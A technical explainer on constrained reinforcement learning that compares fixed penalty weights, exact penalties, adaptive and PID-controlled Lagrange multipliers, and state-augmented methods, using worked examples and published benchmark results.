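*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the agent starts in the left state with probability 0.75 and in the right state otherwise. In the left state, it can stay for a reward of 0 or move right for a reward of 1. In the right state, it can only stay, for a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. The paper expresses the constraint as a second reward, which for these starting probabilities amounts to a cost of 1 for moving and a limit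 of 0.25 on the expected cost.

If the agent stays on the left with probability $p$, its expected return is $0.25+0.75(1-p)$ and its expected cost is $0.75(1-p)$. The return is highest when $p$ is as small as the limit allows, which is 2/3. With a fixed weight on the cost, the agent instead maximises

$$0.25+0.75\,(1-p)(1-\lambda)$$

| Weight on cost | Best policy on the left | Expected return | Expected cost |
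|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always move | 1 | 0.75 |
| Exactly 1 | Any policy | 0.25 to 1 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Above 1 | Always stay | 0.25 | 0 |
| Limit of 0.25 instead of a weight | Stay with probability 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A weight of 0.99 produces three times the permitted cost, and a weight of 1.01 produces an agent that never moves and earns half of what it could. The correct multiplier is exactly 1, but at that weight every policy has the same penalized return, so the training objective doesn't distinguish the constrained optimum, $p=2/3$, from the actor's initial probability.

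The blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average with any strategy, including always playing rock. Her own even mix matters because otherwise Bob could exploit her by changing his strategy. Similarly, at $p=2/3$ the cost equals the limit, so changing the multiplier does not change the value of $J-\lambda(J_c-d)$. At $p=0$ the cost exceeds the limit by 0.5, so raising the multiplier would lower the value without bound.

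The entropy bonus that soft actor-critic adds to keep the policy's choices spread out would break the tie, but it would not necessarily select the right policy. With a bonus weight of 0.2 and $\lambda=1$, the agent stays half the time and its expected cost is 0.375. A $\lambda$ of about 1.14 gives the right policy, but the designer would have to find that number, and it changes with the bonus weight.

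A designer may also object to a policy that chooses actions at random. The post acknowledges that randomising raises problems of accountability and explanation, for instance in an autonomous car. Controlled pseudorandom numbers, it adds, would help only with reproducibility. In the two-state example, the best deterministic policy within the limit is to stay, and a weight above 1 does produce that policy. But in general, even deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, and the best one may earn far less reward than a policy that randomises.

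### What zero duality gap means

A well-known theorem seems to imply the opposite, that a CMDP can be solved through its multipliers. For each $\lambda \ge 0$, let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $J(\pi)-\lambda(J_c(\pi)-d)$ over all policies. This is at least the best return within the limit, because any policy that respects the limit scores at least its own return. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimizes this upper bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best return within the limit.

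*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because return and cost are not convex functions of the policy. The proof averages the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different cost limits. Some policy has exactly that average as its own occupancy measure, so its return and cost are the averages of the other two policies' returns and costs. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the limit, and a standard theorem of convex analysis then implies that the gap is zero.

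In the two-state example, $g(\lambda)$ is $1-0.5\lambda$ up to $\lambda=1$ and $0.25+0.25\lambda$ beyond it. Its minimum, 0.5 at $\lambda=1$, equals the best return within the limit, so the gap is zero, as the theorem requires. But every policy still ties on the penalised objective at $\lambda=1$. The theorem guarantees only that the two values are equal, so a policy that maximises the penalised objective may still exceed the limit.

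Paternain and colleagues nevertheless described the constrained and weighted problems as equivalent, in the sense that both trace the same set of best trade-offs. Two years later, several of them were more careful in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). They proved that every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the weighted objective at the optimal multiplier, but that other policies may maximise it too. If only one policy maximises the weighted objective, it solves the constrained problem. If the constrained problem can only be solved by a randomised policy, there must be several maximisers, because at least one is deterministic and therefore not a solution.

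In one example, an agent patrols three locations. From the base, it must go to one of two regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. A fixed reward could instead give the agent 1 point for each step at the base and a constant number of points for each step in a region. If both regions are worth less than 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If one region is worth more than 1 and more than the other, the agent stays there permanently. If both are worth exactly 1, every policy earns the same. A fixed six-step round, with two steps in each place, would also meet the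 requirement without random choices, but the agent would have to remember where it was in the round.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can use any policy. For a neural network that can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of $\epsilon$ in every state, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by a multiple of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If rewards and costs are at most 1, the relevant multiplier is 1, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 2, compared with a maximum return of 100. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they solved each penalised problem exactly, and it grew when they forced the agent to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike. They acknowledge that most networks in practice output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions,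 which makes them less flexible than the bound assumes.

Averaging occupancy measures works only for one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies agents that must stay within the cost limit under the worst transition probabilities in a given range. In its counterexample, the duality gap is positive unless the range is a single value.

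### A problem that no weight can solve

In the two-state example, the right policy is at least tied for best. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which urges engineers to replace fixed penalties with constraints, gives an example in which the right choice is never even tied for best. The task is to choose $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x\le\epsilon$. Since $\cos x$ falls as $x$ grows, the answer is the largest permitted value, $\arcsin\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.5$ that is $\pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is 0.866.

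With a fixed penalty $c$, the task is to minimise $\cos x+c\sin x$. For any $c$ below 1, the best choice is $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit. For any $c$ above 1, it is 0, which uses none of the allowance. At $c=1$ these two points tie with a score of 1, while $\pi/6$, where $\sin x$ equals the limit, has a worse score of 1.37. The usual conditions for a Lagrange multiplier give $c=0.58$, but $\pi/6$ then has the worst score in the interval.

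An agent could do better by randomising. If it picked 0 half the time and $\pi/2$ the other half, $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ would both average 0.5, and a $\cos x$ of 0.5 is better than 0.866. The example therefore does not contradict the zero-gap theorem, which allows policies to mix actions freely. A deterministic actor such as DDPG's cannot do this because it outputs a single action in each state, and an actor with a single bell-shaped distribution cannot put half its probability at each end. An actor-critic with either kind of network can therefore face the cosine problem even though the underlying CMDP has no gap.

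### Tuning and accountability

Even when a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it may take many training runs. The weight has no meaning on its own because it depends on the units of reward and cost, and a value that works for one task or network often fails for another. With several constraints, the designer has to choose the weights jointly. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and a bisection search needed seven full training runs to find a weight that came within one percentage point of that target.

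In another test, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. None of 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude brought the average within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left it at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. An algorithm that adjusts the multiplier during training reached the target with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid. Its accuracy was 84%, against 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. The comparison is somewhat unfair to penalties, since a few more runs with weights between the two on either side of the target might have found a good one, according to a footnote in the paper. But each extra weight requires another training run, while adjusting the multiplier added only about 5% to the time of each run.

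Their other argument is that a limit makes a team accountable, because it is a public claim that somebody can check. Raising the limit is visibly a decision to accept more harm, while lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. A team could let a language model give a few more unsafe responses in exchange for helpfulness without saying so. This is a good reason to write the limit down, but not by itself a reason to train with it. A team can train with a fixed penalty, measure the finished model's cost and reject the model if that cost is above a published limit.

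Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty describes the problem better than a constraint when the designer only wants less of something and has no threshold in mind. They also grant that fixed penalties fit existing training software and that moderate tuning gives acceptable results in many applications. Constrained training, they acknowledge, can oscillate or diverge. On the cosine problem, the plain method of adjusting the multiplier fails to converge until the designer adds damping, which is another setting to tune. Satisfying a constraint on the training data also does not guarantee satisfying it on new data, though penalties have the same weakness. They argue that when a requirement is not negotiable, these difficulties call for better constrained methods. That seems right for a robot with a real limit on collisions, but designers still have to deal with the difficulties until better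 methods exist.

### Penalising only the excess

The paper's criticism does not extend to penalties on violations alone. An ordinary weight charges the agent for every unit of cost, including the cost that the limit allows. An exact penalty charges only for the excess:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)-\kappa\,\max\{0,\;J_c(\pi)-d\}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a fixed penalty factor, not the controllability of the previous section. In the two-state example, a policy with $p$ above 2/3 is within the limit and incurs no penalty, so it gains by moving more often. Below 2/3, each extra 0.01 of expected cost adds 0.01 of return and a penalty of $0.01\kappa$. The agent therefore does best at $p=2/3$ for any $\kappa$ above 1. With $\kappa=2$, always moving scores 0, always staying scores 0.25 and the constrained optimum scores 0.5. A $\kappa$ of 1,000 gives the same best policy. The designer still has to choose $\kappa$,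 but any value above a threshold works.

The multiplier sets the threshold because it measures how fast the best return rises as the limit loosens. Since that return is a concave function of the limit, exceeding the limit by some amount raises the return by at most the multiplier times that amount. If $\kappa$ is larger than the multiplier, every violation is therefore a net loss. The multiplier is about 1.16 for the robot with the two routes, so with $\kappa=2$ its best policy is again to take the straight route 29% of the time.

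Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built an actor-critic called P3O on this idea. They state as a theorem that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier, but $\kappa$ should be strictly larger. With $\kappa=1$ in the two-state example, every $p$ from 0 to 2/3 ties for the optimum of the penalised problem, and every $p$ below 2/3 breaks the limit.

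The proof also assumes that the constrained solution minimises the Lagrangian, the weighted objective at the optimal multiplier. This holds for the two-state example but fails for the cosine problem, where the multiplier is 0.58 but the best choice at $\kappa=1$ is still $\pi/2$. The exact penalty does recover $\pi/6$ once $\kappa$ exceeds 1.73, and no ordinary weight can do this. However, gradient descent that starts close enough to $\pi/2$ will still end there, however large $\kappa$ is. For a neural network, a $\kappa$ above the multiplier may therefore be too small, and even a large enough $\kappa$ does not guarantee that training finds the constrained solution.

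P3O adds the penalty to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an actor-critic that discourages large policy changes in any one update. Each round has three steps.

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the program averages their costs to estimate the current excess.
2. A cost critic estimates how a proposed change in the policy would raise or lower that excess.
3. If the predicted excess is positive, the program multiplies it by $\kappa$ and subtracts it from the reward objective. Otherwise it updates the policy for reward alone.

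One task rewards a simulated four-legged robot for running in a circle but requires it to stay mostly inside a narrower zone. With a cost limit of 50, P3O reached a return of 254 at a cost of 46. A version of PPO with an adjustable multiplier reached 190 at a cost of 28, well under the limit. CPO reached 214 but exceeded the limit with a cost of 58. In a second task, in which a robot gathers apples among bombs, P3O had the highest return, but its average cost was 0.51, slightly over the limit of 0.5. Each result is an average over five training runs.

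P3O did less well in a later comparison by Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), who tested it in *CSPO* against their own method, which combines an adjustable multiplier with a correction for violations. On a one-legged hopping robot with a cost limit of 25, P3O kept its cost to 24.4 and earned a reward of 1,255, while CSPO earned 1,692 at a cost of 7.1. They argue that P3O depends on large penalty factors, which can amplify errors in the estimated gradient. P3O's own analysis supports this concern, since the policy update relies on states that the old policy visited and the worst-case error this introduces grows in proportion to $\kappa$.

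### Applying the penalty state by state

P3O limits the average cost over whole episodes, so low cost from one starting state can make up for high cost from another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, a set of algorithms for simulated driving, apply the exact penalty in every state separately. The actor minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[-Q(s,\mu(s))+\kappa\,\max\{0,\;Q_c(s,\mu(s))-\delta\}\Big]$$

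where $s$ comes from the replay buffer, $Q_c$ is the cost critic and $\delta$ is the limit on estimated future cost. This is the ordinary actor update with one extra term, which disappears in any state where the critic's estimate is within the limit. They set $\delta=0.1$ and $\kappa=5$.

The state-by-state requirement is stricter. With a limit of 0.25 in each state, the agent in the two-state example would have to stay on the left with probability 0.75 instead of 2/3, because starts on the right could no longer offset the cost of moving. Its return would fall from 0.5 to 0.44.

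The first driving task rewards a car for progress and assigns a cost of 1 to each step above a speed limit. The exact penalty gave the highest reward of the five safe methods and the lowest cost, 5.4 unsafe steps per episode of up to 500. In a second simulator with traffic, the exact penalty averaged 4.3 unsafe steps and completed 73% of the trips. A method that learns a separate multiplier for each state averaged fewer unsafe steps, 3.3, but completed only 68%. Small values of $\kappa$ sometimes failed to reduce the cost, while sufficiently large ones gave almost identical learning curves, as the theory predicts.

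The results still don't meet the constraint. If 5.4 unsafe steps are spread evenly over 500, the discounted future cost at a typical moment is about 1, ten times the limit of 0.1. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, offers an explanation. Each state now has its own multiplier, and $\kappa$ has to exceed the largest of them, which is hard to estimate. In critically dangerous states the multiplier may be infinite. The clearest case is an irrecoverable state, where no action brings the future cost within the limit, so no finite penalty is large enough. The group therefore treats the actor's output as a first guess and uses the cost critic to correct it before the agent acts.

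### Why the excess is not an ordinary reward

A program can subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward at each step, but it cannot apply an exact penalty this way. Whether a unit of cost should be penalized depends on the policy's average cost over all episodes, which the program cannot determine from a single step.

Penalizing each episode for its own excess is not a substitute. In the two-state example, every episode in which the agent moves has a cost of 1, which is 0.75 over the limit. Moving then earns $1-0.75\kappa$, so the agent always moves if $\kappa$ is below 4/3 and never moves if it is above. The penalty therefore acts like an ordinary weight and gives the same all-or-nothing result.

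The program therefore has to rely on a noisy estimate of the average. Suppose it uses batches of 100 episodes in the two-state example. When the true cost is exactly at the limit, roughly half of the batches will have an average cost above it. Each of those batches pushes the agent towards staying with a force of $\kappa-1$, and each of the others pushes it towards moving with a force of 1. The pushes balance when about one batch in $\kappa$ is above the limit. With $\kappa=2$ that happens close to the limit of 0.25. With $\kappa=10$ it happens at an expected cost of about 0.20, so the agent loses a tenth of its return to sampling noise alone. If the expected cost is known exactly, any $\kappa$ above 1 gives the same policy, but when it is estimated, a larger $\kappa$ makes the agent more cautious than the limit requires.

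## Does adjusting the penalty during training solve the problem?

A designer who can't find the right weight in advance can let the training program search for it. After each batch of episodes, the program raises the weight if the average cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\}$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. Researchers call such methods Lagrangian or primal-dual. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the weight, or multiplier, as a learned price for violating the constraint.

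In the two-state example, the limit on expected cost is 0.25, and the best policy changes from always moving to always staying when the weight passes 1. Suppose the weight starts at 0, the step size is 0.6, and the agent finds the best policy for the current weight before each update.

| Update | Weight | Best policy | Expected cost | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Move | 0.75 | +0.30 |
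| 1 | 0.30 | Move | 0.75 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | Move | 0.75 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 0.90 | Move | 0.75 | +0.30 |
| 4 | 1.20 | Stay | 0 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 1.05 | Stay | 0 | −0.15 |
| 6 | 0.90 | Move | 0.75 | +0.30 |

From then on the weight repeats the values 1.20, 1.05 and 0.90. Over one cycle the average cost is 0.25 and the average return is 0.5, which is the constrained optimum, but no single policy in the cycle achieves it. If training stops when the weight is 0.90, the agent has three times the permitted cost, and if it stops at either of the other values, the agent never moves.

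### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) builds this rule into an actor-critic algorithm called RCPO. A single critic learns the value of the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$, and the actor follows it. RCPO updates the multiplier from the measured cost of whole episodes, so the constraint can be something a critic cannot learn directly, such as the average torque over an episode. The critic's discounted cost then only guides the actor towards satisfying the constraint.

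The critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly and the multiplier slowest of all. In the theory, the step sizes shrink over time, and the multiplier's shrinks faster than the actor's. The policy is then effectively fixed while the critic learns, and the multiplier is effectively fixed while the actor learns. In the robot experiments, the multiplier's learning rate was 600 times smaller than the actor's, but that rate shrank by at most 0.1% over a run, so the experiments only approximate these conditions.

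The convergence theorem states that RCPO converges with probability one to a policy that satisfies the constraint. It assumes that every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the original limit, so an agent that keeps reducing its cost cannot get stuck above that limit. This assumption is plausible for a torque limit because a robot can always reduce its torque to zero. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that training may settle on a policy that breaks the limit if the assumption fails. Even if it holds, the theorem does not guarantee the best policy within the limit or bound the cost during training.

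The proof also treats the settled policy as a function of the multiplier. In the two-state example, that function jumps at a weight of 1. The cost differs from the limit on both sides of the jump, so the weight in the table never settles.

Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots that had to keep their average torque below 25%, and compared it with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. A weight of 0.1 was too small for the swimming robot, which used 32.8% torque, and too large for the two-legged cheetah, which earned no reward. RCPO brought the swimmer to 24% with a reward of 73, and the cheetah to 26.7% with a reward of 1,547. It adapted to each robot but finished slightly above the limit on three of the six. On one of those three, a walking robot, the agent with no penalty used 24.6% torque and earned almost six times RCPO's reward. The comparison also favours RCPO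 because neighbouring nonzero weights differ by a factor of at least 1,000.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

The plain update adds up every past excess. When the cost finally falls back to the limit, the weight is therefore at its peak, and it keeps pushing the cost down. It starts to fall only once the cost is below the limit, and by the time it is low again, the agent may be drifting back towards unsafe behaviour. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as integral control, which engineers know to be prone to oscillation. They added the other two terms of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

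$$\lambda=\max\{0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the running sum of excesses (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The three $K$s are gains the designer chooses. With $K_P=K_D=0$, the formula is essentially the plain update.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost falls from 45 to 18 over five batches. With $K_I=0.01$, the weights with and without a proportional gain of 0.02 are:

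| Cost | Excess | Sum of excesses | Integral only | With proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 15 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 32 | 7 | 42 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 0 | 42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 18 | −7 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The proportional term raises the weight immediately and lowers it before the cost reaches the limit. The derivative term acts even earlier, so if the cost rises from 10 to 20, this term raises the weight even though the agent is still within the limit.

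The mathematics is that of a spring with friction. If $x$ stands for the policy's parameters and $g$ for the excess, Stooke and colleagues show that small gradient steps on an equality constraint follow

$$\ddot x+\big(A+\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}\big)\,\dot x+\eta\,g\,\nabla g=0$$

where $A$ is the curvature of the weighted objective and $\beta$ is the strength of the proportional term. The matrix in brackets acts as friction, and the proportional term can only add to it. In the two-state example $A$ is zero, because return and cost both change linearly with the probability of staying. An actor that adjusts this probability gradually, with exact gradients, would therefore swing around the correct value of 2/3 forever under the plain update. With any positive $\beta$ the swings die out and the agent settles at 2/3, which no fixed weight could make it do. A real actor has noisy gradients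 and a curved objective, so this is the best case.

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO and tested it in Safety Gym. They trained separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic trained on $r-\lambda c$ goes out of date when the weight changes quickly. With the plain update, cost overshot or oscillated in most environments. A larger integral gain removed the oscillations but made the weight jump between extremes and lowered returns. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillations while keeping returns high over a wide range of integral gains. The derivative term removed the overshoot that remained in one of the hardest tasks, where a four-legged robot has to press buttons.

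Suitable controller gains, like a suitable fixed weight, depend on the scale of the reward. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning curves were then nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

Others have had less success with PID. In the experiments in *Saute RL*, a car had to reach goals among hazards, and after considerable tuning the PID version did not differ significantly from the plain one. Its mean cost was 13.7, against 16.7 for the plain version, but its worst 1% of episodes had costs above 83, against 64. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that also estimates and cancels disturbances, and shows that the plain and PID updates are special cases of it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*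 (2026) still describes oscillation as common near the limit.

### Why policies break the limit along the way

Another reason is that the weight usually starts at or near zero, so the first policies are optimized for reward with almost no penalty for cost. The program raises the weight only after measuring a violation, and the actor then needs more updates to respond. In the two-state table, the agent exceeds the limit by a factor of three in each of the first four rounds.

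Stooke and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. This lengthens the delay, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. A faster multiplier shortens the delay but no longer meets the condition the proofs depend on. The derivative term can anticipate a violation, but only from a rise in costs the agent has already incurred.

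### Fixed, gradient and PID multipliers compared

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) measures how close the automatic rules come to a well-chosen fixed weight. The tests used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 benchmark suite that has largely replaced Safety Gym. In four navigation tasks, a simple robot on a flat surface circles, reaches a goal, presses buttons or pushes an object while avoiding certain areas and objects. In the other four, simulated bodies called Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant run forward as fast as they can under a speed constraint.

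For each of eight tasks, they trained PPO agents with 25 fixed weights, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They used the curve of return against cost to choose the best fixed weight for each of two cost limits. For each limit, they then trained agents in three ways, with that fixed weight, with the weight adjusted by the plain gradient update, and with the weight adjusted by PID. Every setting had ten random seeds and 35 million steps per run, which makes $8\times(25+3\times2)\times10=2{,}480$ runs.

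The table gives some of the average returns and costs over the last 5% of training, with an asterisk where the average cost exceeded the limit.

| Task | Cost limit | Fixed weight: return / cost | Gradient: return / cost | PID: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5* |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5* | 22.8 / 25.5* | 24.7 / 30.8* |
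| Button | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4* | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6* |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1* | 4.4 / 25.4* | 5.5 / 20.4 |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6* |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8* | 3,332 / 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 / 506* | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

No rule was best in every case, and the best rule often changed with the cost limit on the same task. Among the rules that stayed within the limit, the gradient update had the highest return in seven of the 16 combinations of task and limit, PID in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining case, the goal task with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit. Overall, the average cost exceeded the limit in four cases for the gradient update and in seven each for PID and the fixed weight, though sometimes by very little.

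Individual runs can also exceed the limit when the average is within it. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the fixed weight had an average cost of 284, but the standard deviation across seeds was 428. Because Lagrangian methods do not strictly enforce constraints, Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need.

The fixed weights did worse than "optimal" suggests because the cost is very sensitive to them. Spoor and colleagues chose them from smoothed curves, and on the circle task a weight meant to give a cost of 25 gave a cost of 4.8. They also found that the return lost by tightening the cost limit varies within a task. On Hopper, the return rises steeply with the permitted cost up to about 25, then slowly, then steeply again above 300. In an exactly solved CMDP, the best return is a concave function of the cost limit, so its slope could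 not increase. The second steep rise must therefore come from imperfect training, the restricted policy class or the smoothing.

The experiment is a weaker test of PID than of the gradient update. Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of gains, with the derivative gain at zero, so their "PID" is proportional-integral control. The gains were also tiny. By the paper's formulas, a cost 20 above the limit raises the weight by 0.7 per gradient update but adds only 0.002 to PID's integral term. This slow response may explain why PID's cost on the goal task stayed at 27.5 when the limit was 10.

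### Putting the multiplier into the state

The cycle in the two-state example has the right average cost and return, so one solution is to keep cycling after training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the actor the current multiplier as an extra input. During training, the program draws multipliers at random, and the actor learns the best policy for each one. After training, the agent follows the policy it learned for the current multiplier, while the program keeps measuring the constraint and updating the multiplier.

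An agent that switches behavior as the multipliers change doesn't need a single right policy, so it avoids the failure in which the right policy is at best tied with others at every fixed weight. In the patrol task, where the agent must spend a third of its time in each of two regions, each region's multiplier measures how far behind the agent is there. When the shortfall is large enough, the agent switches to staying in that region. Its long-run average has the right proportions even though no single stretch of ten steps does.

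Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that such an agent satisfies every constraint in the long run with probability one, if some policy satisfies them all with room to spare and the actor has learned the best policy for each multiplier. The agent's average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ bounds how far a single step's constraint signal can be from its required average. In a harder task with four regions, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

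An ordinary primal-dual agent could also keep learning after deployment, but it would have to relearn its policy at every switch. In the patrol task, one multiplier passed the switching point about 8,000 rollouts before the policy responded, and the shortfall grew in the meantime. The augmented agent switches immediately. Its guarantee still covers only the long-run average, which suits a patrol robot that can make up for lost time but doesn't suit a car, since driving carefully afterwards cannot compensate for hitting a pedestrian.

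### Putting the accumulated cost into the state

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add a different quantity to the state, the cost accumulated so far in the episode. If an episode may contain 25 unsafe steps, a robot that has used two of them can take a shortcut across an unsafe patch, while one that has used 24 should go around it. A policy that depends only on the robot's position has to treat both cases alike, whatever the penalty weight, and adding the accumulated cost to the state lets the policy distinguish them.

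They also change what the agent pays for. An episode with total undiscounted cost $D$ keeps its full return if $D\le d$ and loses $\lambda D$ if $D>d$. The agent therefore pays nothing for cost within the allowance. Jiang and colleagues prove that an infinite $\lambda$ gives the best policy that never exceeds the limit, and that finite values are enough for weaker requirements. For a chance constraint with permitted probability $\delta$, it is enough that

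$$\lambda\ge\frac{V_{\text{free}}-V_{\text{strict}}}{\delta\,d}$$

where $V_{\text{free}}$ is the best return without a constraint and $V_{\text{strict}}$ is the best return of a policy that never exceeds the limit.

The robot can cross a patch for a return of 7.29, taking two unsafe steps, or go round it for 5.31. With $d=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on $\lambda$ is 39.6, but the detour is better for any $\lambda$ above 0.99, because the penalty for crossing then exceeds the 1.98 difference in return. If the designer only wants an average of at most one unsafe step, the best policy crosses half the time, for a return of 6.30, and no $\lambda$ makes that the only best policy. The theorem for expected cost therefore guarantees only that the policy satisfies the constraint, not that it is the best policy that does.

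The penalty is also hard for a critic to learn. The step that takes the episode over the limit is penalised for all the cost so far, so with a limit of 25, the penalty is $26\lambda$ for the 26th unsafe step and only $\lambda$ for the next. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises this jump, which the value function has to approximate. The method also divides each penalty by $\gamma^t$ to cancel the discounting, which makes a penalty at step 500 about 152 times larger when $\gamma=0.99$.

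*Saute RL* likewise tracks the cost budget in the state but, in its ideal form, imposes an infinite penalty once the budget runs out. In the car experiment above, the method reduced the mean cost from PID's 13.7 to 0.22, while the return fell only from 2.91 to 2.81. At least 99% of episodes had no cost, so the rest must have averaged at least 22. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a bounded penalty instead, which makes it possible to prove limits on both lost reward and violations during learning.

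### Changing the penalty near the limit

Multipliers have another weakness, according to *SGPC* (2026): the weight falls once the policy is within the limit, so the pressure to stay there fades. The exact penalty in P3O, which charges only for the excess, disappears altogether at that point. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, modify P3O so that the agent gains something by staying inside. Their method, IP3O, keeps a fixed factor $\kappa$ but replaces the excess $\max\{0,x\}$ with

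$$\phi(x)=\begin{cases}x & x\ge 0\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & x<0\end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the cost minus the limit. Inside the limit $\phi$ is negative, which acts as a bonus of up to $\kappa\alpha$. The pressure to reduce cost fades gradually as the agent moves further inside. With $\alpha=0.5$, it has dropped to 37% of its full strength when the cost is 0.5 below the limit.

Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O has the same solution as the constrained problem if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. The two-state example is a counterexample. With $\kappa=2$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the agent's best policy has an expected cost of 0.18 and a return of 0.43, whereas the solution to the constrained problem has an expected cost of 0.25 and a return of 0.5. With $\alpha=0.5$, the agent never moves. The bonus thus creates a safety margin but lowers the agent's return. A margin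 can still be useful, because noisy cost estimates would otherwise push the agent back and forth across the limit.

With a cost limit of 25 and $\alpha=0.5$, IP3O kept four running robots within the limit and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed within it. It had the fewest violations overall on these tasks and on a second suite. On the Safety-Gymnasium goal and button tasks, Hazra and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, and the agent earned more reward but often broke the limit. The designer no longer tunes a multiplier but has to choose $\alpha$ for each family of tasks, as well as $\kappa$.

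CSPO, by Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the adjustable multiplier and adds a temporary correction while the agent is over the limit. The effective weight is

$$\lambda+\beta\,\frac{\max\{0,\,g\}}{\|\nabla g\|^2}$$

where $g$ is the excess, $\nabla g$ is how quickly it changes with the policy's parameters, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is now the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove. Where the cost barely responds to changes in the policy, the correction is large. Where it responds strongly, a small correction is enough and a large one would overshoot. With an excess of 10 and $\beta=0.3$, the weight rises by 0.75 if the gradient has length 2 but by only 0.12 if it has length 5. The correction vanishes inside the limit, so it does not move the constrained optimum as IP3O's bonus does.

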